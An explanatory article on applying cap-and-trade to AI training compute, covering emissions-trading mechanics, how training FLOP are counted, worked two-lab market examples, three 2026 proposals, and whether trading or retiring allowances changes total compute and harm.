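# Cap-and-trade for AI training compute, and whether retiring allowances would reduce its use

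## What is cap-and-trade, and what would it limit in AI training?

Cap-and-trade is a form of regulation that limits the total amount of an activity and uses a market to allocate it. A government sets the total, called the cap, and divides it into allowances, each permitting one unit of the activity. Anyone who does the activity has to hand in enough allowances to cover it, and allowance holders can buy and sell them. Its best-known use is limiting air pollution. Schwartz's *Condensed Version of Marketable Permit Report*, a draft study for an agency that advises the US government on administrative procedure, also describes tradable fishing quotas, radio spectrum licences and airport landing slots.

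Several people have proposed cap-and-trade for training compute, the computation used to train large AI models, but no government has adopted it. The closest existing examples are pollution markets, and the European one shows most fully how such a system works.

### The yearly cycle

The European Union's Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) has run since 2005 and covers power stations, factories, airlines and shipping companies. Each allowance permits its holder to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an amount of another greenhouse gas with the same warming effect.

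The EU fixes its emissions cap in advance and lowers it each year, so firms can see well ahead how scarce allowances will become. The 2026 cap for power stations and factories is 1,185 million tonnes, according to the International Carbon Action Partnership's factsheet *EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*.

Governments then auction up to 57% of the allowances and give away much of the rest, largely to industries that might otherwise lose business to countries with no carbon price. In theory, giving allowances away doesn't weaken the incentive to cut emissions. Schwartz compares the firm to a ticket scalper, who charges the going price whether he bought the ticket or found it on the ground. A factory that uses a free allowance gives up the money it could have made by selling it, which was €73.43 at the 2025 average auction price.

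Trading moves emissions cuts to wherever they cost least. Suppose, to use Schwartz's example, that one plant can cut a tonne for $1 and another only for $1,000. If a regulator orders each to cut one tonne, the cuts cost $1,001. If the first plant instead cuts two tonnes and sells its spare allowance to the second, emissions fall by the same amount and the cuts cost $2. This saving is most of the economic case for cap-and-trade.

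Each firm must measure its emissions under a monitoring plan approved by a national authority. According to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*, the firm must submit a report on the past calendar year's emissions by 31 March, after an accredited outside verifier has checked it. By 30 September, the firm must surrender allowances equal to the verified total, handing them to the regulator to account for its emissions.

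A firm that surrenders too few allowances pays €100 for each missing tonne, a figure that rises with inflation, and the authorities publish its name. It also still owes the missing allowances, which the scheme's directive (European Union, 2024, consolidated text) adds to the number it must surrender the following year. This debt protects the cap more than the fine does. With a fine alone, any firm could emit as much as it liked for €100 a tonne, and the cap would fail once allowances cost more than that. Because paying the fine doesn't cancel the debt, this year's excess is taken from a later year's supply. The US Acid Rain Program, a market for sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants, has the same two penalties, as the US Environmental Protection Agency explains in *How Do Emissions Trading Programs Work?*.

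A firm with allowances left over can sell them or bank them for a later period. EU allowances issued since 2013 never expire. The EU forbids borrowing allowances from future years, and *Cap and Trade Basics*, a primer from the US climate policy group C2ES, reports that most schemes do the same. Emissions in a single year can exceed that year's cap if firms banked enough allowances earlier, so the cap strictly limits only total emissions since the scheme began.

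### Surrender and retirement

An allowance can leave the market permanently in two ways, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to reduce total emissions. When a firm surrenders an allowance for a tonne it has already emitted, the authorities cancel the allowance. The EU directive also requires member states to cancel an allowance at any time if its holder asks. This is called retirement, and it removes the allowance before it has covered any emissions.

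Official sources don't always distinguish surrender from retirement. Under *Banking, Expiration, and Voluntary Retirement*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, the state "retires" both the allowances that polluters surrender and those that owners volunteer. *Buying Allowances*, an older EPA page, used the word only for allowances that environmental groups hold back so that nobody can use them to cover emissions. The EPA's sense is the useful one, since surrender is what ordinarily happens to an allowance. Whether retirement in this sense lowers the total depends on the cap and on how the regulator responds.

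### What there is to count

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the model does its task well. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run.

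A cap on training compute would limit the total number of operations performed, measured in FLOP, rather than the speed of the computer, measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed. Under the cap, a lab with slow chips would need the same allowances as a lab with fast ones for the same training run.

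For language models there is a handy rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

These models read text as word fragments called tokens. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on how models improve with scale, explains the factor of 6. For each token, the forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes roughly twice as many, for a total of about 6.

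The European Commission (2025), in guidelines on the EU's AI Act, applies the rule to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

That is about 400 A100s running at full speed for a week. In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so it would take about 800 at the 50% utilisation the Commission assumes elsewhere. A model trained with this much compute is small. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and puts extra duties on its developer, once training passes 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than a hundred times as much compute.

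The rule gives an estimate. Many recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design that uses only some of the parameters for any given token, so the estimate for these models should count only the active parameters. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report of a small language model, counts parameters this way when comparing its model's compute with that of rivals. It also warns that the published figures cover different stages of training for different models.

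Those stages make compute harder to count. The rule of thumb works well for the first stage, pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text.

Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts problems, a scoring procedure rewards the good attempts, and training makes similar attempts more likely. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts the compute for three steps: generating the attempts, running a reference model over them to calculate each one's probability under that model, and updating the parameters. The first two steps each take a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter per token, and the third takes the usual six. If the reference model is the same size as the model being trained, the total is about 10 FLOP per parameter per token.

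Labs also run experiments to test methods or data in search of a better training recipe. A lab may throw away every model these experiments produce and keep only what its staff learned.

Inference, which means running a finished model to answer users, needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. A scheme that capped only training would not limit the amount of inference.

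Computation for training is hard to distinguish from computation for serving customers, because a model does the same arithmetic when it answers a customer as when it generates practice attempts for reinforcement learning or writes synthetic text to train its successor. The difference is how the output is used. The Commission decides by purpose and generally counts any compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, provided that the data is not public. Safety evaluations do not count, nor does exploratory research that helps only through lessons learnt by humans.

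Heim and Koessler would use a narrower definition that counts only pretraining. They argued in 2024 that fine-tuning, the further training of an already pretrained model, usually added only around 1% to the total and was impractical to keep re-measuring. A 1% error hardly matters for a threshold that sorts models into big and small, but leaving out a stage matters more under a cap. Every counted operation then has a price, so labs have a reason to move work into stages that aren't counted.

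### Why regulators look at compute

Building a model also takes data, algorithms and skilled people, and a government could try to ration any of these, but compute is the easiest to ration. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues give four reasons in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Chips are physical objects, so a government can keep them from someone, whereas anyone can copy a file of data or code. Regulators can measure what chips do. Finally, few companies can make advanced chips or the equipment to make them, and as of 2024 several steps in the supply chain often had just one dominant firm.

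Measurement matters most for a market, because a market needs something to count. Compute has an advantage here because it can be calculated in two ways. One is the rule of thumb above. The other multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they actually reached. A developer that understated one figure would have to make the other match, and the firm that rents out the chips may have its own records.

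Heim and Koessler call compute an imperfect proxy for risk, suitable as a first filter, and point out that better algorithms keep reducing the compute a given capability requires. Laws such as the AI Act use it roughly that way, with a threshold that triggers duties for each model separately. Under the Act, a developer may train as many models above 10²⁵ FLOP as it likes if it meets those duties. Cap-and-trade would rely more heavily on compute as a measure, because it would limit all developers' combined training compute.

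### A market with two labs

To see what such a limit would do, suppose two labs, A and B, buy training compute in fixed-size units. Each lab does its most promising work first, so each further unit is worth a little less to it than the last. After q units, lab A values its next unit at $(100 − q) million and lab B at $(60 − q) million, after subtracting the cost of chips and power.

With no cap, each lab keeps using more units until another is worth nothing to it. Lab A uses 100 units and lab B uses 60, for a total of 160.

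Now a regulator caps the total at 100 and gives each lab 50 allowances. If the labs cannot trade, each uses its 50. Another unit would then be worth 50 to lab A, while lab B's last unit is worth only 10 to B. Both would gain if B sold A an allowance at any price between 10 and 50.

If they can trade, and both take the market price p as given, lab A uses units until the next is worth p, which happens at 100 − p. Lab B stops at 60 − p. The price has to bring their combined use down to the cap:

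(100 − p) + (60 − p) = 100, so p = 30

Lab A ends up with 70 units and lab B with 30, so B has sold A 20 allowances at 30 each, for a total of 600. Those 20 units are worth 800 to A, because their value to A falls evenly from 50 to 30 and averages 40. They were worth 400 to B, an average of 20 each. The trade therefore creates a gain of 400, which at this price happens to be split equally, with 200 going to each lab.

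| | Lab A uses | Lab B uses | Total use | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 100 | 60 | 160 | 6,800 |
| Cap of 100, equal split, no trading | 50 | 50 | 100 | 5,500 |
| Cap of 100, with trading | 70 | 30 | 100 | 5,900 |

The cap costs the labs 1,300 if they cannot trade and 900 if they can. Total use is 100 either way. The cap causes all of the reduction, and trading lowers the cost by moving compute to the lab that values it more. Who gets the allowances first doesn't change how much compute each lab uses. If the regulator had given all 100 to lab B, B would have sold 70 of them. If it had auctioned them, it would have collected 3,000 and the labs would still have used 70 and 30.

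A cap of 200 would not have limited the labs, because they would have used only 160 units. Forty allowances would have gone unused, and the price would have been zero. Economists say a cap "binds" only when it is below what people would otherwise use, and a price above zero shows that it does.

The example's assumptions favor the scheme. Two real labs would know that they could affect the price, and each might rather deny its rival compute than sell to it. The example also assumes that the regulator sees every unit, no lab can train abroad, and the cap never changes. The first question is therefore whether a market like this could work for real AI developers. The second is whether, if an outsider bought and retired 10 of the 100 allowances, the labs would train with 90 units or the missing 10 would be replaced some other way.

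## Who has proposed tradable compute allowances, and what would they cap?

Three proposals published in 2026 would create tradable allowances for AI compute. One would cap large training runs, much as the market with two labs does. Another would cap the compute used for running finished models, but not for training. The third would cap the building of chips and robots.

### Permits for high-stakes training runs

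Joel Christoph's short World Economic Forum article, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, comes closest to proposing a cap on training compute. Christoph imagines a regulator that uses compute thresholds and signs of what a model can do to decide which training runs are "high-stakes". The regulator would cap the total compute available for those runs in each period. Developers would obtain tradable permits in units of compute, at least some of them at auction.

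Christoph adds a risk multiplier to the usual design. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and the danger of misuse, and the results would raise or lower the number of permits the developer needs. Christoph gives no figures, but suppose a run uses 100 units of compute and each unit normally requires a $1 million permit. A developer with a multiplier of 0.8 would need 80 permits and spend $70 million less than one with a multiplier of 1.5, which would need 150. Labs would therefore have a reason to pay for security and evaluations that cost less than the permits they save.

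The multiplier also loosens the cap. If the regulator issues 1,000 permits and the average multiplier is 1, developers can use 1,000 units of compute. If their safeguards improve and the average falls to 0.8, the same permits cover 1,250 units. The regulator has fixed only the total risk-weighted compute, so actual compute grows as evaluators become more satisfied with the safeguards. Christoph, who writes that "compute is not harm", may accept this, but it matters to anyone who wants a firm limit on training. The regulator could hold total compute steady by issuing fewer permits as multipliers fall. A lab that became safer would still gain compute relative to its rivals, but if every lab improved equally, none would have more than before.

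Christoph compares the multiplier to the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier assets, and accepts that those rules invite gaming too. The regulator would enforce the permits by auditing developers at random and raising the penalties for repeated or serious violations. This is meant to make compliance cheaper than evasion without requiring the regulator to monitor every training run in real time. Auction revenue could pay for auditors and evaluation facilities in countries that lack them.

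Christoph acknowledges that developers might split a large run into pieces that each fall below the threshold, and that a government might use the monitoring system to spy on private research. The proposal is still a sketch because it doesn't suggest a size for the cap, a length for the period or a government to run the scheme.

### Free allowances for running models

Bornstein and Bedi (2026) go into more detail in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, but they worry instead that the cost of compute shuts academics and small companies out of leading AI work and that the electricity it uses causes emissions. They want a market that rewards efficiency, and they cite the Chinese lab DeepSeek as evidence that scarcity can produce it. US export controls kept the best chips from Chinese developers, and DeepSeek found ways to match leading models at a fraction of the cost.

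Bornstein and Bedi's allowances would cover only inference. They argue that a cap on all compute would be harsh, unrealistic and damaging to research, whereas companies earn their money from inference. Inference also uses a lot of compute. OpenAI handles about 2.5 billion prompts a day, and Bornstein and Bedi estimate that an average prompt takes 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. That comes to roughly 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, not far below their figure for training a state-of-the-art model.

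Every company whose use exceeds a set number of FLOP would have to take part. Each year the regulator would give it free allowances according to a formula that existing carbon markets use:

A = O × B × C

A is the number of allowances, which Bornstein and Bedi would denominate in units of power, such as megawatts. O is the company's output, meaning the FLOP it uses, perhaps averaged over two years. B is a benchmark for the electricity each FLOP should take. C is an "assistance factor", normally 1, which the regulator could raise for a company that uses clean energy or lower for one that broke last year's rules. The allowances would be free because Bornstein and Bedi fear companies would otherwise move abroad.

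Suppose the benchmark is one unit of electricity per unit of compute, and two companies each ran 100 units of compute. Each receives 100 allowances. The more efficient company needs 80 and sells the other 20 to its rival, which needs 120. Both have a reason to use less electricity per unit of compute, as Bornstein and Bedi intend.

Now suppose both companies double their business. Once the average catches up, the regulator gives each of them 200 allowances, and their total electricity use doubles from 200 to 400 within the rules. The formula encourages companies to use less electricity per FLOP but doesn't limit the total. Bornstein and Bedi say explicitly that output stays uncapped. By their own distinction, the scheme is closer to a "credit program" than to cap-and-trade, because in a credit program companies earn credits for beating a baseline and total emissions can rise as an industry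 grows.

They expect the benchmark to fall each year as companies become more efficient, and total FLOP to fall with it, but a fall in total FLOP doesn't follow from a lower benchmark. If E is the electricity a company actually needs per FLOP, its free allowances cover A/E FLOP, or O × (B/E) × C. When B and E both halve, the company can run as many FLOP as before.

### What their model proves

Bornstein and Bedi support the proposal with a model of a single company, which they say proves that cap-and-trade reduces computation. The company uses x FLOP. More compute improves its AI's performance, but by less and less, so they write the remaining error as 1/xᵏ, where k is a positive number. Each FLOP costs a for electricity, cooling and so on. The company chooses x to maximise its utility:

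u = −x⁻ᵏ − ax

One more FLOP reduces the error by k/xᵏ⁺¹. The company keeps adding compute until this equals the cost a, which happens at

x* = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

With k = 1 and a = 0.01, the company uses √100 = 10 units.

Next, give the company free allowances for F units and let it buy or sell at a price b. If it sells y, its utility is −x⁻ᵏ − ax + by, and x + y cannot exceed F. (A negative y means that it buys.) Since a leftover allowance always fetches something, the company sells whatever it doesn't use, so y = F − x. Putting that into the utility gives

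u = −x⁻ᵏ − (a + b)x + bF

A unit of compute now costs a + b, counting the lost sale of an allowance. The best choice becomes

x* = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

The paper charts two values for the price b. The first is the square root of a, or 0.1 here, which cuts use from 10 to √(1/0.11), or about 3. The other, 0.01, cuts use only to about 7.

The answer doesn't depend on F, just as the initial split didn't affect use in the two-lab example. Bornstein and Bedi stress that a company can be better off than with no scheme if F is large enough. With F = 10 and b = 0.1, the company sells seven allowances for 0.7, and its utility rises from −0.2 to about 0.34.

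The algebra is right, but it describes one company facing a price someone has already chosen. The cap determined the price of 30 in the two-lab market, but nothing determines b here. Suppose every company is like this one and holds allowances for 10 units. At a price of 0.1, they would all want to sell seven and nobody would want to buy. The price would drop to zero, every company would go back to using 10, and the gain would disappear.

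For identical companies, the market-clearing price is b = k/Fᵏ⁺¹ − a. To get a price of 0.1, the regulator would have to issue each company allowances for only about 3 units. Each company's use would then fall to about 3 because its allowances would cover no more. No company would have any to spare, and each one's utility would be about −0.36, lower than with no scheme. If companies differed, some could still profit, but only by selling allowances to others.

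The model also differs from the proposed allocation formula. It treats F as fixed, but under A = O × B × C a company receives more free allowances when it uses more compute. If a company is exactly at the benchmark and, for simplicity, its allowances are based on the same year's use, it needs one FLOP's worth of allowances for each extra FLOP and receives the same amount free. It therefore uses 10, as if the scheme didn't exist. A slightly more efficient company, which receives allowances for 1.05 FLOP for every FLOP it uses, would make money on the allowances and expand its use to about 14. Averaging over two years delays this feedback but doesn't remove it. So the proof that companies use less compute doesn't cover the allocation rule that Bornstein and Bedi propose.

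None of this would restrict training directly. If a version of the scheme did make inference expensive, a lab might use some of its idle chips to train models.

### Permits to build chips and robots

The largest of the three schemes is a small part of Plan A, the course set out in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The group presents this year-by-year scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the US and China agree to slow AI down so that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

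Even with the slowdown, AI and robots take over much of the world's work, and by 2032–33 the economy is growing about 85% a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, explained in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that governments then restrict growth because they fear it will be destabilising. One concern is the balance of power between the US and China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by a blogger who wrote a little of the scenario, calculates that if the US grew 150% a year and China 100%, the ratio of the US economy to China's would increase ninefold within ten years.

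The participating countries therefore let their total production of robots and compute grow no more than fourfold a year. Kokotajlo put the limit at about one doubling a year, but that figure seems to describe growth in the economy rather than in robots and compute. In 2032 the US is capped at 80 million robots and computing hardware equivalent to 5 billion H100s, an Nvidia data-centre chip. The hardware cap is about 40,000 times the 120,000 H100s that Bornstein and Bedi think OpenAI needs, at a minimum, to answer its users today.

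The commentary *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes a plan in which governments auction permits and use the proceeds to pay citizens a dividend. Permits become the main bottleneck, and one for a robot costs around $200,000. If the US sold permits for all 80 million robots at that price, it would raise $16 trillion, or roughly $47,000 per American. According to Astral Codex Ten, the dividend starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, because the plan ties it to the amount of compute. Only 8% of Americans still have jobs a year or two later, so the permits would be a major source of people's income as well as a limit on growth.

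These permits matter much less for training, though. A chip permit limits how much hardware exists, but the owner could run the chip for years on any work the agreement allows. Other rules govern what anyone may train. Under them, the US and China set a ceiling on how capable AI systems can be, raise it together, and stop raising it in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. If someone bought a chip permit and retired it, the world would have one chip fewer, but the lost computation might well have gone to serving customers rather than training. Kokotajlo also told 80,000 Hours that the growth limit isn't one of Plan A's core principles.

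Plan A includes another possible market, one more closely related to training. Monitored data centres would hold nearly all specialised AI chips, but a government could in theory train a dangerous model on ordinary computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* estimates that this would take 5–10% of the world's consumer hardware in 2026, far too much to gather in secret. The margin would shrink if factories made many more consumer chips. If production were heading for about twice the current level, Plan A suggests cap-and-trade for those chips, a redesign that makes them useless for training AI, or both. With both, the cap would apply only to chips without the redesign.

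### Dividing the caps between the US and China

The initial split of permits matters more when the caps are national. Unless permits can be traded across borders, the split determines how many robots and chips each country gets, and therefore its economic and military strength.

There is no obvious formula for setting the caps. China makes more industrial and humanoid robots than the US, so caps based on existing numbers would preserve its lead. Equal caps per person would allow China about four times as many robots as the US. In the scenario, the US is well ahead in compute when the talks begin, which might help negotiators trade an advantage in chips for one in robots. They would still have to agree on what counts as a robot, and a country with a tight cap would have an incentive to classify its machines as something else.

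Plan A also has no procedure for settling such disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes this criticism of the whole agreement. When the two governments in the scenario disagree about a new training method, the US president telephones Xi Jinping and they bargain and threaten until they reach a deal. The critique argues that neither country would accept such a loose arrangement while each could destroy the other's data centres. A fixed voting rule would be no easier to agree on, because whichever country expected to be outvoted would reject it.

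One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. The author argued that even if countries had to improvise case by case, transparency and mutual deterrence would improve on the present situation. That may be a fair defence of the agreement as a whole, but it is less convincing for a permit market. A permit's value depends on next year's cap, so bidders would have to guess what countries would decide. They would also have to allow for the deal collapsing, in which case the plan is to destroy all the computing hardware built under it.

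The caps might also never bind. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the AI Futures Project acknowledges two schools of thought on the economics of AI and says that mainstream economists start from today's growth of about 3% a year. If they are right, nobody will want to quadruple production every year, and the permits will be worth nothing.

### The three designs compared

| | Christoph | Bornstein and Bedi | AI Futures Project |
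|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Risk-weighted compute for high-stakes training runs | Electricity per FLOP in inference; the total can grow | Production of computing hardware and robots |
| Who needs allowances | Developers of those runs | Companies above a set level of FLOP use | Whoever adds new hardware or robots |
| How the regulator issues them | At least partly by auction | Free, by A = O × B × C | By auction |
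| Purpose | Reward safety and fund oversight in poorer countries | Cut emissions and help smaller companies and academics | Slow growth, keep rivals in balance and pay a dividend |
| Outside buyers | Not addressed | Not addressed; companies trade with one another | Unclear |
| Retirement | Not addressed | Not addressed; companies can bank allowances | Unclear |

Christoph's permits are the only ones in the table that an outsider could sensibly buy to reduce training, if the rules allowed it. Ten permits cover 10 units of compute for a developer with a multiplier of 1, but 12.5 units for a safer developer with a multiplier of 0.8, so the same purchase would remove more compute from safer labs. Bornstein and Bedi's formula sets no fixed total, so a buyer could hold allowances back this year, but the regulator would issue new ones next year based on how much compute companies had used.

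### Limits without a market

Governments could also limit compute without allowing trading. According to 80,000 Hours, one of the first steps Kokotajlo recommends to the US is a rule that labs devote 80% of their compute to serving customers and 20% to research and development. A lab with a million chips could use 200,000 for research, including training. If it bought another million, it could use 400,000, so the rule would slow research relative to sales without capping the total. Labs would also have nothing to trade, since one that used only 10% of its compute for research couldn't sell the other 10%.

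The AI Futures Project describes a stricter alternative to Plan A, called Plan S, in which companies may keep running their existing models but may not create new ones. This amounts to a training cap of zero. Outsiders would have no allowances to retire, and a lab that valued training more than its rivals did could not buy any.

Taxes are another option. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, call for research on a surcharge on inference, which governments would collect at the point of sale. They worry that automation will erode the tax base, and they like that a country could collect the tax where people use AI, even if the data centre is abroad. Bornstein and Bedi's equations suit this kind of tax better than cap-and-trade, because a government that taxes compute itself chooses b. The amount of compute then depends on how companies respond to the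 price, and someone who wanted less of it would have to lobby for a higher tax.

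## Is a unit of training compute enough like a tonne of carbon for trading to work?

Cap-and-trade fixes the total amount of an activity and lets the market decide who does it. This works for carbon dioxide because a tonne warms the planet by the same amount whether it comes from a Polish steelworks or a Spanish power station. But the harm from a unit of training compute may depend on who uses it. If it does, trading could increase the total harm even while the cap holds.

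### What the argument for trading assumes

John Dales, a Toronto economist who worked on the pollution of the Great Lakes, proposed tradable pollution rights in 1968. According to Berta's *Efficiency Without Optimality* (2020), Dales doubted that anyone could measure the damage from dirty water well enough to calculate the ideal level of pollution. Politicians would have to pick the total, but the market would allocate the rights, and Dales liked that "no person, or agency, has to set the price".

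Montgomery (1972), in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, proved that such a market meets the chosen limit at the lowest total cost, assuming that firms minimise their costs and that none can move the price. As in the two-lab market, the last unit cut costs the same at every firm, whichever firms receive the permits initially, so shifting cuts between firms could not save money.

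*On Marketable Air-Pollution Permits* (Krupnick, Oates and Van De Verg, 1983) explains that Montgomery's permits covered pollution at particular places, so he didn't have to assume that every tonne does equal harm wherever it comes from. A factory upwind of three towns needed permits for all three, in proportion to how much of its smoke reached each one. Permits for the same town were interchangeable because each allowed the same amount of pollution there. Carbon dioxide needs only one kind of permit because it mixes through the whole atmosphere.

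*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a blog post by felipecalerof, argues that a unit of compute is not enough like a tonne of carbon. A FLOP that a leading lab spends on frontier research may do more harm than one at a startup, so felipecalerof finds cap-and-trade less attractive for AI than for carbon. The objection is plausible, but its importance depends on which labs would buy the allowances, how large their models would be and when they would train them.

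### Who trains, and how carefully

Suppose each unit of compute does a fixed amount of harm to the rest of the world, but the amount differs between lab A and lab B. In the earlier example, trading moved 20 units from B to A and made the labs $400 million better off. If A is the more dangerous lab, the trade also increases harm by 20 times the difference in harm per unit. The trade is then worthwhile only if each of A's units does less than $20 million more harm than each of B's. If A is the safer lab, the trade reduces both harm and costs.

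The answer therefore depends on whether the labs that pay most for compute are also the most dangerous. felipecalerof thinks they might be if the main worry is AI speeding up AI research. A lab close to having AI that could do this would gain a lot from more compute.

Something similar happened in the US market for sulphur dioxide, which does much more damage near cities than in the countryside. Every tonne counted the same, but plants where cuts were expensive tended to be in places where pollution did the most damage, and they bought allowances from rural plants. *The social cost of trading* (Henry, Muller and Mendelsohn, 2011) estimates that trading saved $0.7–2.1 billion a year. Using a conservative value for the risk of death, it estimates that the trades added $0.8–1.1 billion a year in damage compared with the initial allocation. Using the EPA's values, the added damage was $2.4–3.2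 billion a year, more than the trades saved.

Economists' remedy is a trading ratio. If a tonne emitted in one place does 50 times the damage of a tonne emitted in another, a plant in the first place must buy 50 tonnes from a plant in the second to emit one more of its own. Total damage then stays the same however much firms trade. An article from the Cato Institute gives 50 times as the actual difference in damage between sulphur dioxide in large eastern US cities and in the rural West. Muller and Mendelsohn (2009), in *Efficient Pollution Regulation*, calculated that such ratios would save $310–940 million a year in the sulphur market.

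Christoph's risk multiplier would be a trading ratio for compute. Suppose lab A's units do twice the harm of lab B's, so A must surrender two allowances per unit and B one. If each lab uses 50 units, they need 150 allowances in total. If the regulator issues 150 and lets the labs trade, the price settles at 22, with A using 56 units and B using 38. Estimated harm is the same as before the trade, whereas one-for-one trading would have raised it by 13%. The labs gain $90 million from trading instead of $400 million, because the ratio rules out most of the trades that were profitable only because other people bore the added harm.

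This works if the regulator knows that the ratio is two. Muller and Mendelsohn could estimate theirs with a model of how pollution spreads and whom it harms. In an earlier draft, *Efficient Pollution Regulations* (2007), they describe adding one tonne of a pollutant at one source, recalculating the damage for the whole country, and repeating this for six pollutants at nearly 10,000 sources. Even so, Fraas and Lutter argued in a published comment on the work, *Efficient Pollution Regulation* (2012), that the estimates weren't ready for regulators to use. For nitrogen oxides in many urban counties, the estimated damage was negative, so a ratio based on it would have made no sense.

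Using the wrong trading ratios can be worse than using none. *Market-based Emissions Regulation When Damages Vary Across Sources* (Fowlie and Muller, 2013) uses data from a major US emissions market to compare plain trading with trading weighted by damage. Weighted trading did worse, apparently because cutting emissions cost more than regulators would have expected when setting the terms.

Nobody has a comparable model for AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that direct estimates of risk are too unreliable to settle decisions on their own, but can inform them alongside other evidence. A risk multiplier gives an estimate much more weight, because it converts the number directly into a bill. The paper also warns that risk limits reward artificially low estimates, and a developer under Christoph's scheme would have good reason to look for a lenient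 evaluator.

The regulator could instead sort labs into classes and forbid trade between classes. Krupnick and colleagues discuss a similar scheme for air pollution, in which firms trade only within their own zone, and point out that smaller zones have fewer traders. That would be a serious problem for frontier AI, since a class could easily contain only one lab.

### The size of the largest run

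Even if every lab were equally careful, harm might depend on how much compute goes into a single model. One run of 100 units may produce a model with abilities that ten runs of 10 units would not. A cap on total compute would treat the two cases the same, even if the single large run could cause more harm.

In the two-lab market, assume that each lab puts all its compute into one run and that the harm from a run is the square of its size, so a run twice as large does four times the harm. Squaring makes the arithmetic easy, but there is no evidence for that particular curve. Without trading, each lab uses 50 units and harm is 50² + 50² = 5,000 points. Trading takes them to 70 and 30, which raises harm by 16%, to 70² + 30² = 5,800 points, even though total compute stays within the cap.

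Now an outsider retires 10 allowances. The labs end up with 65 and 25 units, and harm falls from 5,800 to 4,850, slightly below the 5,000 that the labs would have caused without trading. Roughly the first eight retired allowances only offset the harm added by trading. If only the largest run mattered, retirement would offset even less of the effect of trading, because that run would fall from 70 to 65 units, compared with 50 before any trading.

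Trading is worth $400 million to the labs and adds 800 points of harm, so it does more good than harm only if each point does less than $0.5 million of damage.

Concentration can look better under a different assumption. If a run is dangerous only above 40 units, both labs train dangerous models without trading, but only A does if they trade. If the threshold is 60 instead, neither lab crosses it until they trade. felipecalerof makes the related point that limits on individual companies hold back the leaders while others catch up. Someone who fears a close race, or many labs with dangerous models, might prefer one lab to be well ahead.

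If large runs are the main danger, a regulator could require more allowances per unit for larger runs. For example, a run of *q* units might need *q*²/50 allowances. A 50-unit run would still need 50, but a 70-unit run would need 98, nearly the whole cap. If the labs trade under this rule, A trains with about 61 units and B with 36. Harm stays at 5,000 points and the labs keep more than half the gain from trading.

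A ceiling on single runs is simpler. With a ceiling of 60 units and ordinary trading, A stops at 60 and B uses the other 40.

| | Lab A | Lab B | Total use | Value to labs ($ million) | Harm (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 100, no trading | 50 | 50 | 100 | 5,500 | 5,000 |
| One-for-one trading | 70 | 30 | 100 | 5,900 | 5,800 |
| One-for-one trading, 10 allowances retired | 65 | 25 | 90 | 5,575 | 4,850 |
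| More allowances per unit for larger runs | 61 | 36 | 97 | 5,746 | 5,000 |
| Trading with a ceiling of 60 per run | 60 | 40 | 100 | 5,800 | 5,200 |

Both repairs give labs a reason to disguise one large run as several small ones. Under the rising rate, a 70-unit run needs 98 allowances, but two 35-unit runs need only 49 in total. The regulator wants the lower requirement to apply if the lab really trains two smaller models, but not if the second run continues training the model from the first.

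A ceiling also changes which lab cuts its compute when somebody retires allowances. Lab A values its 60th unit at 40, well above the market price, so it would keep all 60 units if an outsider retired 10 allowances. Total compute would still fall by 10, but the whole cut would come from the smaller Lab B, which would drop from 40 units to 30.

Some kind of ceiling on individual runs would be especially important if the cap covered experiments as well as finished models. felipecalerof puts final training runs at only about 10% of a lab's research compute, citing an estimate for one lab in one year. If that is typical, a lab could give up most of its experiments and make its largest run almost ten times bigger without using more compute in total. Few labs would want to go that far, but a cap on total compute wouldn't prevent it.

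### Saving allowances for later

Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long that a tonne emitted this year does nearly the same harm as one emitted five years from now, so letting firms bank allowances does little damage. Williams (2002), in *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, recommends banking for pollutants that build up in this way, but not for those whose harm depends on how much people emit in each period. With smoke, for example, a very dirty year followed by a clean one can do more harm than two average years.

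Training compute partly resembles both. A trained model lasts, and so does what the lab learned from making it. But one of the main reasons to slow AI down is to give people time to prepare, so timing matters too. felipecalerof argues that extra time is worth most in a "critical window" shortly before a dangerous ability arrives, when researchers can experiment on systems similar to the ones they are worried about.

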